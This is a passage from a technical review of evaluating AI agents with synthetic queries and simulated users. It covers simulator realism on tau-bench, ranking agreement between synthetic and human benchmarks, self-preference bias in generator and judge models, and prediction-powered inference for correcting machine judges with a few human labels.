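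The overall difference is small, but there are larger errors in both directions for particular groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three simulated runs out of five. Part of the first difference may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a 30% chance of success will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so the agent had probably failed some of these tasks by chance. This kind of luck is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, though each of these figures is based on only three tasks.

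The agent's success rate also varied with the user's dialect, a difference that a single simulated customer can't reveal. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, although one of the two groups had only 22 people.

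Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style. They tended to give all their information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, while people were more likely to object. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rates above those it achieves with people.

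To measure likeness, they counted features of the conversations, such as polite phrases or repeated information, and compared the simulator's value M with the human value H:

likeness = 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

If people used a polite phrase in 20% of their messages and a simulator used one in 60%, the likeness score would be 50. An overall index combines four such measures of behaviour with a measure of the agent's success rates and a measure of how users rate the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on this index. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a realistic ceiling for a simulator.

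The differences in success rates were smaller than the differences in behaviour. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between success rates with simulated and human customers across these levels. On this measure, success rates with two groups of people differed by 8.1 points. The gap between simulated and human customers was 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the simulator and 17.2 with GPT-5.1. A simulator can therefore sound unlike a person and still produce fairly realistic scores, but a newer model won't necessarily do so.

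Progress on this problem has been slow. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) uses a version of the index without the user ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 on this version, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator in the earlier study, would have scored 76.4. A small model trained specifically to imitate users scored 80.2, compared with 91.8 for people. The small model was weakest in communication style, where it scored 62 and people scored 87.

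Matching the average success rate is also too easy a test for a simulator. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares simulated conversations with human ones on τ²-bench, where the agent succeeded with people 61% of the time. Among simulators using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the one given no description of the user came closest to that rate, ahead of every method designed to imitate particular users. An agent could succeed 61% of the time with a simulator yet fail in different conversations than it did with people. The paper therefore also checks whether the same conversations fail, and for the same reasons.

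In both τ-bench studies, people followed instructions to role-play customers with a fictional order to return, and they lost nothing if the agent got it wrong. Real customers may be angrier or less clear about what they want, and they bring problems that no benchmark author thought of. The studies measure the effect of simulating the conversation, but not the effect of using tasks that researchers wrote.

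Evidence from programming is more favourable to simulators. *SWE-Together* (2026) showed four annotators pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. They chose the simulated session 46% of the time (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they did little better than guessing. The 312 judgements covered only 52 tasks, so that interval is probably too narrow. The annotators also judged only whether the sessions looked real. An agent could still succeed more often with simulated users if, for example, they supplied a missing detail slightly sooner than real users did.

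## Do synthetic queries rank systems in the same order as real ones?

The main defence of synthetic tests is that they can rank systems correctly even if their scores are wrong. Someone choosing between two agents may therefore not mind that synthetic queries are too easy, as long as they are too easy for both. In published comparisons, synthetic questions have usually ranked much stronger systems above much weaker ones, but they have been far less reliable for systems of similar quality. Nearly all the evidence comes from question answering, not from agents.

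### The equal-bias condition

Let r be a system's success rate on real queries and b the bias of the synthetic set for that system. Leaving out chance error, the system scores r + b on the synthetic set. For systems A and B,

A's synthetic lead = (r_A − r_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If the bias is the same for both systems (the equal-bias condition), the second bracket is zero and the synthetic queries give A's true lead. The order can be correct even when the biases differ, because A stays ahead as long as any extra bias in B's favour is smaller than A's true lead. It therefore takes much more unequal bias to reverse a 20-point lead than a 2-point lead.

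| System | Real queries | Synthetic, equal bias | Synthetic, unequal bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% (+15) | 70% (+10) |
| B | 55% | 70% (+15) | 75% (+20) |
| C | 45% | 60% (+15) | 60% (+15) |
| D | 40% | 55% (+15) | 55% (+15) |

The average bias is 15 points in both synthetic columns, but in the last one B scores higher than A, so a buyer would pick the wrong system. Adding more queries of the same kind would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

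This mistake barely lowers the usual summary figures. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line (1 is a perfect fit), is 0.90 between the first and last columns. The Spearman correlation, which does the same for ranks, is 0.80. Even a Pearson correlation of 1 doesn't guarantee equal bias across systems. If every lead on the synthetic set were half its real size, the correlation would be perfect, but a buyer deciding whether a lead justifies a higher price would be misled.

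### Generated exam questions

The most favourable results come from multiple-choice questions. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presented BenchMaker, which writes a test from a short description of a skill. A language model, by default GPT-4o mini, writes each question and checks it step by step. The model then answers the question several times. If its most common answer differs from the label, it compares the reasoning behind each and chooses between them. It uses the questions it often gets wrong as examples for writing harder ones.

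The team compared BenchMaker's tests with three human-made benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene). They generated 500 questions per subject, at half a cent per question, and gave both versions to 12 language models. The models' scores on the two versions had an average Pearson correlation of 0.953 and an average Spearman correlation of 0.966. When the team simply asked the model for questions, without the checks and other refinements, the Pearson correlation on MATH was 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the full method.

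A manual check of 80 generated questions found six faulty ones, three with a wrong label and three with no correct option. Yuan and colleagues argue that such faults need not change the ranking. Their argument assumes that two models do equally well on the faulty questions, which is the equal-bias condition again. Under that assumption, if a share K of the questions is faulty, the measured gap between the models is (1 − K) times the gap on the sound questions. With 7.5% faulty questions, a 10-point lead would appear as 9.25 points, and detecting it would take about a sixth more questions.

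Benchmarks generated from documents have given more mixed results. For seven MMLU subjects, *YourBench* generated new questions from a few Wikipedia pages each. Average scores over the seven subjects ranked eight models in the same order as the original questions did, even though the new questions were harder. This perfect match applies only to the averages. Across 56 pairs of scores, one pair for each model in each subject, the Spearman correlation was only 0.30. Some of that drop may come from subjects becoming harder or easier relative to one another, which would not change the order of models within a subject.

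Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, used 12 existing sets of human questions, most tied to a passage of text. They had language models write new questions about the same passages, then tested 13 models on both versions. With a mixture of questions from five generators, the Spearman correlation between models' scores on the two versions was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions but 0.61 for open-ended ones. The lower figure is probably the better guide for agents, which rarely get a list of options.

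The choice of generator mattered even more. For multiple-choice questions, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.25 with a small Llama model as the generator to 0.92 with Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such long and detailed questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%. An evaluator would notice such scores, but couldn't tell most good generators from mediocre ones without human questions for comparison.

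Majurski and Matuszek also rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro from free textbooks, using a single generator. The Spearman correlation with the original was 0.83. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found 111 fully correct.

### Changing the search or changing the model

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. They used four datasets, each with 94 to 100 human questions and 100 that GPT-4o wrote from the documents. Two of the datasets are public and based on Wikipedia. In the other two, the human questions are real ones that people had asked chatbots at the software company Pega.

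The first experiment compared four systems that used the same language model but different search settings. Three passed the model at most one, five or ten passages that met a minimum relevance, and the fourth passed ten with no minimum. The researchers compared the rankings from synthetic and real queries using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On one measure of how well answers matched the reference answers, tau averaged 0.84 over the four datasets. On two others it averaged 0.67, which is equivalent to putting five of the six pairs in the same order.

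The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared five language models, or four on one of the datasets. This time, the human and synthetic rankings differed substantially. For several combinations of dataset and measure, tau was low, meaning the two rankings had little in common. In some cases it was negative, meaning more pairs of models were in opposite order in the two rankings than in the same order.

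Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that different models write in different styles, which makes their scores more sensitive to how a question is phrased, and that the questions GPT-4o wrote may have suited GPT-4o. The first experiment was also an easier test because passing on more text generally helped with both kinds of question, which made the order of the settings fairly obvious.

The ranking of search systems and the gaps between their scores can change when real questions replace synthetic ones. In the study of the Warsaw university chatbot, three search systems scored up to 8 points apart on generated questions but within about 2 points of one another on students' questions.

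### Wrong labels that suit their author

A language model that writes both the questions and the labels may repeat its own mistakes when it takes the test, and get credit for them. Yuan, Li and colleagues measured this effect in *Silencer* (2025), a follow-up to BenchMaker. Seven models each generated tests, and every model took all the tests. To compare tests of different difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models. On average, a model's relative score was higher on its own test than on the human-made benchmark, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that would otherwise match a group average of 50% would therefore score about 55% on its own mathematics test.

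To find the cause, they changed one ingredient at a time:

| What came from the model under test | Extra relative score, mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| only the labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |

(In the middle row, another model, o3-mini, stood in for the human who would reword and label the questions.)

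Wrong labels were by far the largest source of bias. They break the assumption behind BenchMaker's argument, because the model that wrote a wrong label is more likely than other models to give the same wrong answer. Synthetic queries whose labels come from a program, such as NetArena's, avoid this problem.

In this second study, the correlation between BenchMaker's tests and the human-made ones was only 0.79 for mathematics, 0.68 for language understanding and 0.65 for HellaSwag. These figures are averages over several generators, and the models under test were different from those in the first study. Each subject also had only 50 questions instead of 500, so part of the drop is probably chance error. Combining tests from several generators, with further corrections, raised the correlations to between 0.81 and 0.94. Generating more questions did little to reduce the bias, which stayed at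 about 0.021 in a simple mixture of several models' tests as the number of questions per subject rose from 50 to 200.

Some models did relatively badly on nearly all the generated tests. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the models having seen the human-made questions in training. If they are right, the generated tests may have ranked the models more fairly than the human benchmark did.

### Familiar writing and friendly judges

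A generator's style can also help its own model family. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models then translated the texts into English, and each judged the translations of the texts it had written. On average across the four languages, each model ranked itself first.

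To separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of judging the translations, the researchers also scored the translations with an independent program. Each model still ranked higher on its own texts than on its rivals' texts, by 0.09 to 0.24 places in a ranking of three. When the model also judged the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

This is probably because the models write these languages poorly and reuse a few patterns. Each model's texts were similar even when the topics differed, and 22% of Gemini's contained heavy repetition. Selecting the most varied texts reduced the bias. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, they showed little or no preference for themselves.

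In a second experiment with general chatbot prompts, Xu and colleagues describe the bias as near zero for English and Korean. It was near zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other two models ranked it. Writing style is probably less of a concern for English queries than for queries in languages with little training data, though it can still affect the ranking of systems of similar quality. When the three models ranked much weaker open models, they largely agreed, because the differences in quality were larger than most of the bias.

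Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether a language model favours search systems that use related models. GPT-4 wrote 18 of the 31 synthetic queries in the collection they studied, and T5, an older Google model, wrote the other 13. The researchers grouped the search systems by whether they used GPT, T5, both or neither, and fitted a statistical model to 5,740 scores. GPT-4 judged all kinds of system leniently, but on one of two quality measures it gave GPT-based systems a further 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.006). On the other measure, the extra advantage could have been due to chance (p = 0.25).

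This is evidence of slight favouritism in machine judgments. The evidence that GPT-4's queries favour GPT-based systems is much weaker. The statistical model has no term for that combination, so the only evidence is scatter plots in which GPT-based systems tend to score higher on GPT-4's queries than on human ones, and GPT-4 wrote only 18 of the queries. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that synthetic data distort absolute scores more than rankings, but they warn that they had only one test collection.

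### Testing one skill more than users do

Bias can differ between systems even if no generator favours models from its own family. Suppose agent A carries out clear requests very well but handles vague ones poorly, while agent B performs more evenly across the two.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear requests | 90% | 80% |
| Vague requests | 40% | 60% |
| Synthetic set, 90% clear | 85% | 78% |
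| Real requests, 40% clear | 60% | 68% |

The synthetic set overstates A's success rate by 25 points and B's by 10, so their order reverses. This can happen even if every label is correct and every query is one that some user might send, because the synthetic set contains different proportions of each kind of query than real use does.

Van Elburg and colleagues found something similar when they measured search with context precision, which assesses whether the useful passages appear near the top of the results. On synthetic questions it was high under every setting, because the single best passage usually held the answer. On most of the human datasets, though, a system limited to one passage did clearly worse. The average agreement between the synthetic and human rankings on this measure was 0.08, close to none. A generator that writes each question from one document tends to make questions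 that one document can answer, and these questions penalize weak search too little.

Gill and colleagues compared human-written and generated reading tests. GPT-4o ranked last of five models on the human-written CondaQA questions but first on the generated ones. The published scores don't show whether style, the mix of skills or chance explains the difference.

### What a high correlation can hide

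The precision of a correlation between two rankings depends heavily on the number of systems. Five systems can finish in 120 different orders, so a synthetic ranking unrelated to the real one would still match it perfectly one time in 120. It would put at least eight of the ten pairs in the right order about 12% of the time. With four systems, a perfect match happens by chance one time in 24. Van Elburg and colleagues compared four search settings by seven quality measures on four datasets. That makes 28 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one perfect match. They didn't test for statistical significance because they had so few systems.

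*BenchMaker* provides better evidence because it compares 12 models. A correlation of 0.95 across 12 models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.99, by a standard approximation. *YourBench* ranked eight models perfectly, which would happen by chance only once in 40,320 times.

A correlation also depends on how different the systems are. BenchMaker's tests ranked models that included phi-2 and Vicuna-7B, two small models from 2023, and the much stronger Qwen-Plus. Almost any sensible test would put Qwen-Plus above phi-2.

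Suppose the systems' real success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the bias varies independently from system to system with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even with unlimited queries, the correlation between real and synthetic scores would be

15/√(15² + 5²) = 0.95

For systems whose real success rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same biases would give a correlation of 2/√(2² + 5²), or 0.37. If the biases follow a bell curve, the synthetic set would put two systems in the wrong order about 2% of the time when they are 15 points apart and 39% of the time when they are 2 points apart.

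*OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, shows the same pattern with real models, although it compares multiple-choice with open-ended questions rather than synthetic with human ones. The correlation between the two formats was 0.94 over all 11 models but 0.21 over the four proprietary ones. The 0.21 is very uncertain because it covers only four models, but the 0.94 clearly isn't enough to determine how those four compare.

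### Rankings of agents

Only two of the comparisons between synthetic and human-written queries involve systems that plan or act over several steps. In the larger one, *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) generated 1,000 customer-service conversations for each of the two domains in τ-bench. Its software extracts the rules from the company's instructions to its agent, uses a language model to estimate how likely each pair of rules is to come up together, and picks chains of related rules. For each chain, it creates a customer request and matching database records.

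| Model | Airline, τ-bench | Airline, IntellAgent | Retail, τ-bench | Retail, IntellAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 70% | 69% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 70% | 51% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 63% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 55% | 46% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28% | 53% | 44% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21% | 40% | 31% | 48% |

The Pearson correlation was 0.98 for airline and 0.92 for retail. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed places, in retail, and they were 1 point apart on τ-bench. With six models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the retail correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.99.

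The sizes of the leads matched less closely. In retail, the synthetic conversations raised most models' scores by 12 to 17 points but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 2. Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 18 points to 3. If all the scores are independent, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 2 to 28 points. This interval makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because the pair is the most extreme in the table. Someone deciding whether Sonnet was worth a higher price could have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests.

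Two findings count against the idea that GPT-4o favoured itself, although it wrote the synthetic conversations, played the customer and judged the results. It gained no more than Gemini 1.5 Flash did in retail, and Sonnet had no comparable loss in the airline domain. The two benchmarks measure somewhat different things. IntellAgent checks whether the agent followed the rules during the conversation, including whether it obtained the customer's consent, which τ-bench doesn't test. IntellAgent also starts each chain from a rule picked at random, with every rule equally likely, although customers surely raise some rules more often than others. Levi and Kadar found that the order of the models changed between types of rule, so a more realistic mix could produce a different ranking.

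Agreement with τ-bench is also only indirect validation, since researchers wrote τ-bench's tasks and a language model plays its customers too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that synthetic benchmarks often lack direct human validation, and proposes checking the benchmark itself for faults, such as inconsistent tasks or company rules that no task covers. These checks don't require a second benchmark or many agents, but a benchmark could pass them and still have a different mix of requests from what real customers ask for.

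The other comparison, ChinaTravel, includes some requests written by people. It covers few systems, but the GPT-4o version of the planner scored higher than the DeepSeek-V3 version on the easy synthetic requests and lower on the human ones.

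## How can a few real queries and many synthetic ones be used together?

If a synthetic set overstates an agent's success rate by 10 points, even an unlimited number of its queries estimates that rate no better than about 25 real ones would. Synthetic queries can still make the estimate from a small real test more precise, but only if the evaluator knows something about how the two kinds of query are related.

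### When 25 real queries are as good as a million synthetic ones

The usual way to compare a noisy estimate with a biased one is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. Suppose a test gives p + b + e, where p is the true success rate, b is the bias and e is a chance error that averages zero. The squared distance from p is b² + 2be + e². The middle term averages zero, which leaves

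mean squared error = bias² + variance

A random sample of n real queries has no bias, so its mean squared error is p(1 − p)/n. An unlimited synthetic set has no variance, so its mean squared error is b². The two are equal when

n = p(1 − p)/b²

At a success rate of 50%, this gives 0.25/0.01 = 25 real queries for a bias of 10 points and 100 for a bias of 5 points. The gaps in published tests are often larger. ChinaTravel's original planner scored about 16 points higher on easy synthetic requests than on the first human set. About 10 human requests would therefore have predicted its score on other human requests of that kind as well as any number of easy synthetic ones.

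The rule is different for comparing two agents, because any bias they share cancels out and only the difference between their biases matters. The variance is that of the paired gap, (d − g²)/n, where d is the share of queries on which the agents differ and g is the true gap. The last column below assumes that d is 20% and g is small.

| Bias, or difference in bias | Real queries that do as well for one agent's success rate | Real queries that do as well for the gap between two agents |
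|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 | 500 |
| 5 points | 100 | 80 |
| 10 points | 25 | 20 |
| 15 points | 11 | 9 |

If an unlimited synthetic set overstates one agent's score by 10 points and the other's by 15, its estimate of the difference between them is off by 5 points, and 80 real queries estimate that difference just as accurately. When the set overstates both scores equally, the errors cancel, so no number of real queries can give a more accurate estimate.

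Averaging all the queries together is a poor way to combine them. With 40 real queries and 1,000 synthetic ones, the synthetic set gets 96% of the weight, so a 10-point bias in its scores shifts the average by 9.6 points. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that such pooling often leads to badly biased estimates.

In theory, a weighted average can do much better. With the best weights, an unlimited synthetic set with a 10-point bias would help as much as adding 25 real queries to the 40. But the best weights depend on the size of the bias, which the evaluator has to estimate from the same 40 queries. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that such methods do poorly when the bias is comparable to 1/√n. For 40 queries that is 16 points, about the size of the gap in ChinaTravel.

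### Correcting a machine judge with human labels

Some evaluators have many real queries but few labels. A company may have logged thousands of requests to its agent but be able to pay experts to grade only 50 of the results. A language model could grade all of them, but it may be too lenient or too strict. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes an apparent choice between a small human-graded sample with high variance and a large machine-graded sample with a bias.

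Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. The judge grades every run, people grade a random few, and the runs that both have graded show how far off the judge is:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled runs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the labelled runs

Suppose the judge passes 65% of 1,000 unlabelled runs. On 50 labelled runs, it passes 33 (66%) and the human graders pass 27 (54%). The judge is 12 points too lenient, so the corrected pass rate is estimated at 65 − 12 = 53%.

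A refined version controls how much influence the judge has:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled runs − judge's average on labelled runs)

The bracketed term measures whether the labelled sample happened to be easier or harder than the rest. In the example it is −1 point, because the judge passed slightly more of the labelled runs. Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

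The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. With n labelled runs, N unlabelled runs and the best λ, the data are worth

n / (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

labelled runs. For 50 labelled runs, 1,000 unlabelled ones and a correlation of 0.8, this is 50/(1 − 0.64/1.05), or 128. The standard error for an agent that passes half its queries falls from 7.1 points to 4.4.

| Correlation between judge and human grades | 50 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled runs are worth |
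|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 labelled runs |
| 0.5 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 94 |
| 0.8 | 128 |
| 0.9 | 219 |

More unlabelled runs would add little. With an unlimited number and a correlation of 0.8, the total rises only from 128 to 139.

A high rate of agreement between a judge's grades and the true outcomes doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If an agent passes half its queries and the judge is right 90% of the time, erring equally in both directions, the correlation is 0.8. If the agent passes 95% of its queries and the judge passes a random 95% of the runs, the judge is unbiased and still right about 90% of the time, but the correlation is zero because its grades contain no information about which runs succeeded.

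In *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence in place of a judge. The resulting estimates were as precise as those from about 50% more labelled images without the method.

Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the method on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and agents in which experts had marked whether the agent's behaviour was a security risk. The true share of risky conversations was 52.5%. The estimate from Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, was 65.5%, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers kept a random 100 of the expert labels and hid the rest.

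| Method | Average width of the 90% interval (points) | The 100 labels were worth |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 16.4 | 100 |
| Correction with randomly chosen labels | 13.7 | 143 |
| More labels where the judge was unsure | 13.5 | 148 |
| Separate corrections for five fields, such as finance | 13.1 | 157 |

All four methods produced intervals that contained the true share about as often as they should. The judge's verdicts alone gave intervals only 6.6 points wide, but these were centred on the wrong value and contained the true share far less than 90% of the time.

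The method is less reliable with very few labels, because the evaluator must also use them to choose λ. Mani and colleagues show that, for normally distributed scores, the refined version beats the human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. They also found that the usual intervals tend to be too narrow when the same labels are used to choose λ and to compute the estimate. Martinon and colleagues advise having at least 50 labels, or 50 per group if each group gets its own correction, and using a bootstrap method when there are fewer. Their own test averaged only 20 labels per field, so its good results may not hold elsewhere.

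Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of labels needed, but the evaluator must still run the agent on every unlabelled query. At the average of $1.84 per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid, 1,000 unlabelled runs cost $1,840 and add as much precision as 78 more labelled runs. Running and labelling 78 more queries is cheaper if a label costs less than about $22. If the label is a reference answer or a test program, the evaluator can also reuse it for the next agent, but must pay for the 1,000 runs again. The method is most attractive for an agent already in use, whose runs already exist.

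### The limit on label savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate at grading than the agent is at its own task, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. An evaluator with 50 labels can then get at most the precision that 100 labels would give without the judge, however many runs the judge grades.

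The proof assumes that grades are pass or fail and that the labelled runs are a random sample. "No better" means the judge agrees with the true grade at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most one half. Since n labels are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²), they are worth at most 2n.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and the judge is wrong about 10 of the 100. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 failures but also 10 successful runs. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and 50 labels are worth at most 90.

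The limit matters most for strong agents. An agent that succeeds half the time meets the condition only if the judge is no better than chance, so a judge that is right 90% of the time can more than double the value of 50 labels for such an agent.

In tests on MMLU and a set of chatbot comparisons, the best possible saving was usually well below the limit. With pass-or-fail grades, it exceeded the limit only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence on a scale instead increased the saving a little.

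If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the labels can exceed this limit and be worth up to four times their number. Such a judge is plausible for some agent tasks. For example, checking that a reservation exists is easier than making one. But people mostly use machine judges for work that is hard to check.

Dorner and colleagues also show that, without any correction, a judge's labels can rank the best model last. Suppose the labels are the judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions, and every model under test correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. Each of those additional correct answers contradicts the judge and lowers the model's score.

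### Why the correction fails on synthetic queries

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled and unlabelled queries to come from the same population, so 1,000 synthetic queries cannot simply replace the 1,000 unlabelled real ones. Boyeau and colleagues' method meets this requirement because the "synthetic data" in their paper's subtitle are machine-made labels for real inputs.

With synthetic queries, the average result of the formula is

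p + λ × (judge's average on synthetic runs − judge's average on real runs)

The bracket no longer averages zero. Suppose the judge is perfect and the agent passes 60% of real queries and 75% of synthetic ones. The judge and the human graders agree on every labelled real run, so with λ = 1 the correction is zero and the estimate is 75%. The procedure corrects only for the judge's bias, so the 15-point bias from the synthetic queries stays in the estimate. The interval would also be narrow, which makes the error harder to notice.

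*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) states that any valid method has to assume or learn how the synthetic data relate to the real data. There are at least three ways to do this for agents.

Each synthetic query can be paired with a real one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) did this for robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They drew real arrangements of objects at random and built a simulated twin of each. The robot attempted every twin but only a random few of the real arrangements. They then used the average difference between the real and simulated results in those few pairs to correct the average over all the twins, which reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%. In one case they report, the simulation was too unlike reality to help.

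A company could similarly turn each logged request into a synthetic version with invented names and a label computed by a program. It is acceptable for the synthetic versions to all be too easy, as long as they come from a random sample of real requests and the evaluator also tests the agent on some of the originals.

Variation between runs of the same query limits how much synthetic queries can help. In Miller's example, where differences between queries account for a third of the variance in scores, one run on a perfect synthetic twin has a correlation of only 0.33 with one run on the original query. Adding twins would then give fifty real queries the precision of at most 56. Running each twin many times would raise that limit to 75.

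An evaluator who knows that earlier agents scored 15 points too high on a synthetic set could subtract 15 points from a new agent's score, but this assumes that the gap is stable across agents. In IntellAgent's retail tests, five of the six models scored an average of 15.4 points higher than on τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, scored 71% on IntellAgent and 69% on τ-bench. Subtracting the average gap would have predicted 56% on τ-bench, increasing the error from 2 points to 13.

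**Reweighting by type of query.** If 10% of real requests are counting tasks and 90% are requests to add equipment, the evaluator can average the synthetic scores for the two types in those proportions. The evaluator can estimate the proportions from a sample of unlabelled requests, which takes much less work than labelling them. The method assumes that synthetic and real queries of the same type are equally hard, which was mostly untrue in the study of the Warsaw university chatbot. Reweighting also can't fill gaps in the synthetic set. Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of the students' questions, but Kucia and Gawlik found no generated questions in that category.

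### Measuring how closely a synthetic set resembles a real one

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that compares a synthetic test set for tool-calling agents with the real set it is meant to replace or extend. The software examines the requests, the reference tool calls and the final outputs.

Validity is the share of synthetic items whose reference tool calls or outputs fulfil the request. By default, a language model judges whether they do. On 100 items, its agreement with human annotators was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

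Fidelity is how closely the synthetic set resembles the real one. For example, SynAE compares how often each tool appears in the two sets and which tools tend to follow which, and it measures the share of synthetic items that are close in meaning to a real one. It also runs several agents on both sets and compares their success rates and rankings.

Diversity is how much the items differ from one another. One measure, the Vendi score, is roughly the number of effectively different items, so a set of identical items scores 1. Another measure is how evenly the items are spread over categories the evaluator chooses, such as cities.

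The researchers used three existing benchmarks as the "real" data: 225 conversations about tourist attractions (T1), 200 multi-step tool-calling tasks (BFCL) and 260 yes-or-no planning questions (ACP). They then made synthetic versions with known faults by blanking out words and having a model fill them in, repeating one item many times, replacing correct tool calls with wrong ones, or having a model write new items from a few examples.

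They conclude that no single measure is enough, and their results for T1 give several reasons:

- With 90% of the words blanked out and refilled, the Vendi score of the conversations rose from 9.8 to 25.0, which looks like an improvement. But only 24% of the outputs still lay close to a real one, and the conversations were less evenly spread over cities and types of attraction.
- When one conversation made up 90% of the set, 88% of the outputs still lay close to a real one. The Vendi score of the conversations, at 1.5, exposed the repetition.
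- Items written without any examples resembled the real ones least by several measures, yet the agents' average success rates differed by only 3.3 points from those on the real set. This was the smallest difference for any of the altered sets.
- A set made from a single conversation repeated throughout still ranked the three test agents correctly.

The last result reflects the weakness of the ranking check more than the quality of the set, because even a useless set has a one-in-six chance of ranking three agents correctly. Similar text also doesn't guarantee similar scores, so an evaluator has to run agents on both sets to measure the bias.

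One such comparison on T1 is further evidence against a stable gap. The researchers generated two sets with the same model, one at a low temperature and the other at a higher temperature.

| Set | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| Synthetic, temperature 0.1 | 100% | 56% | 64% |
| Synthetic, temperature 0.5 | 100% | 32% | 30% |

On the second synthetic set, the success rate fell by 32 points for Agent 2 and by 66 for Agent 3. Agent 3 had led by 32 points on the original items and now trailed by 2. The 2-point gap could be chance, but the 34-point change is too large for that. Synthetic items are usually easier than the originals, but these were harder, so an evaluator can't assume the direction of the bias.

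SynAE is probably most useful for finding faults that a generator's author can fix. In one trial, the researchers removed most conversations about certain types of attraction, then tried to restore the variety. Replacing keywords, such as "art" with "sporting", raised diversity but cut validity to 82%, because the rest of the conversation still concerned museums and concerts. New conversations written by GPT-4o mini restored nearly all the lost diversity and kept validity at 99%.

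### How many real queries the check needs

Estimating the bias of a synthetic set takes as many real queries as estimating the success rate directly. The bias is the gap between an agent's success rates on synthetic and real queries, and with an unlimited synthetic set, all the chance error in that gap comes from the real queries. If the agent passes half of the real queries, 40 of them give the bias to within about 15 percentage points, and getting within 5 points takes about 385.

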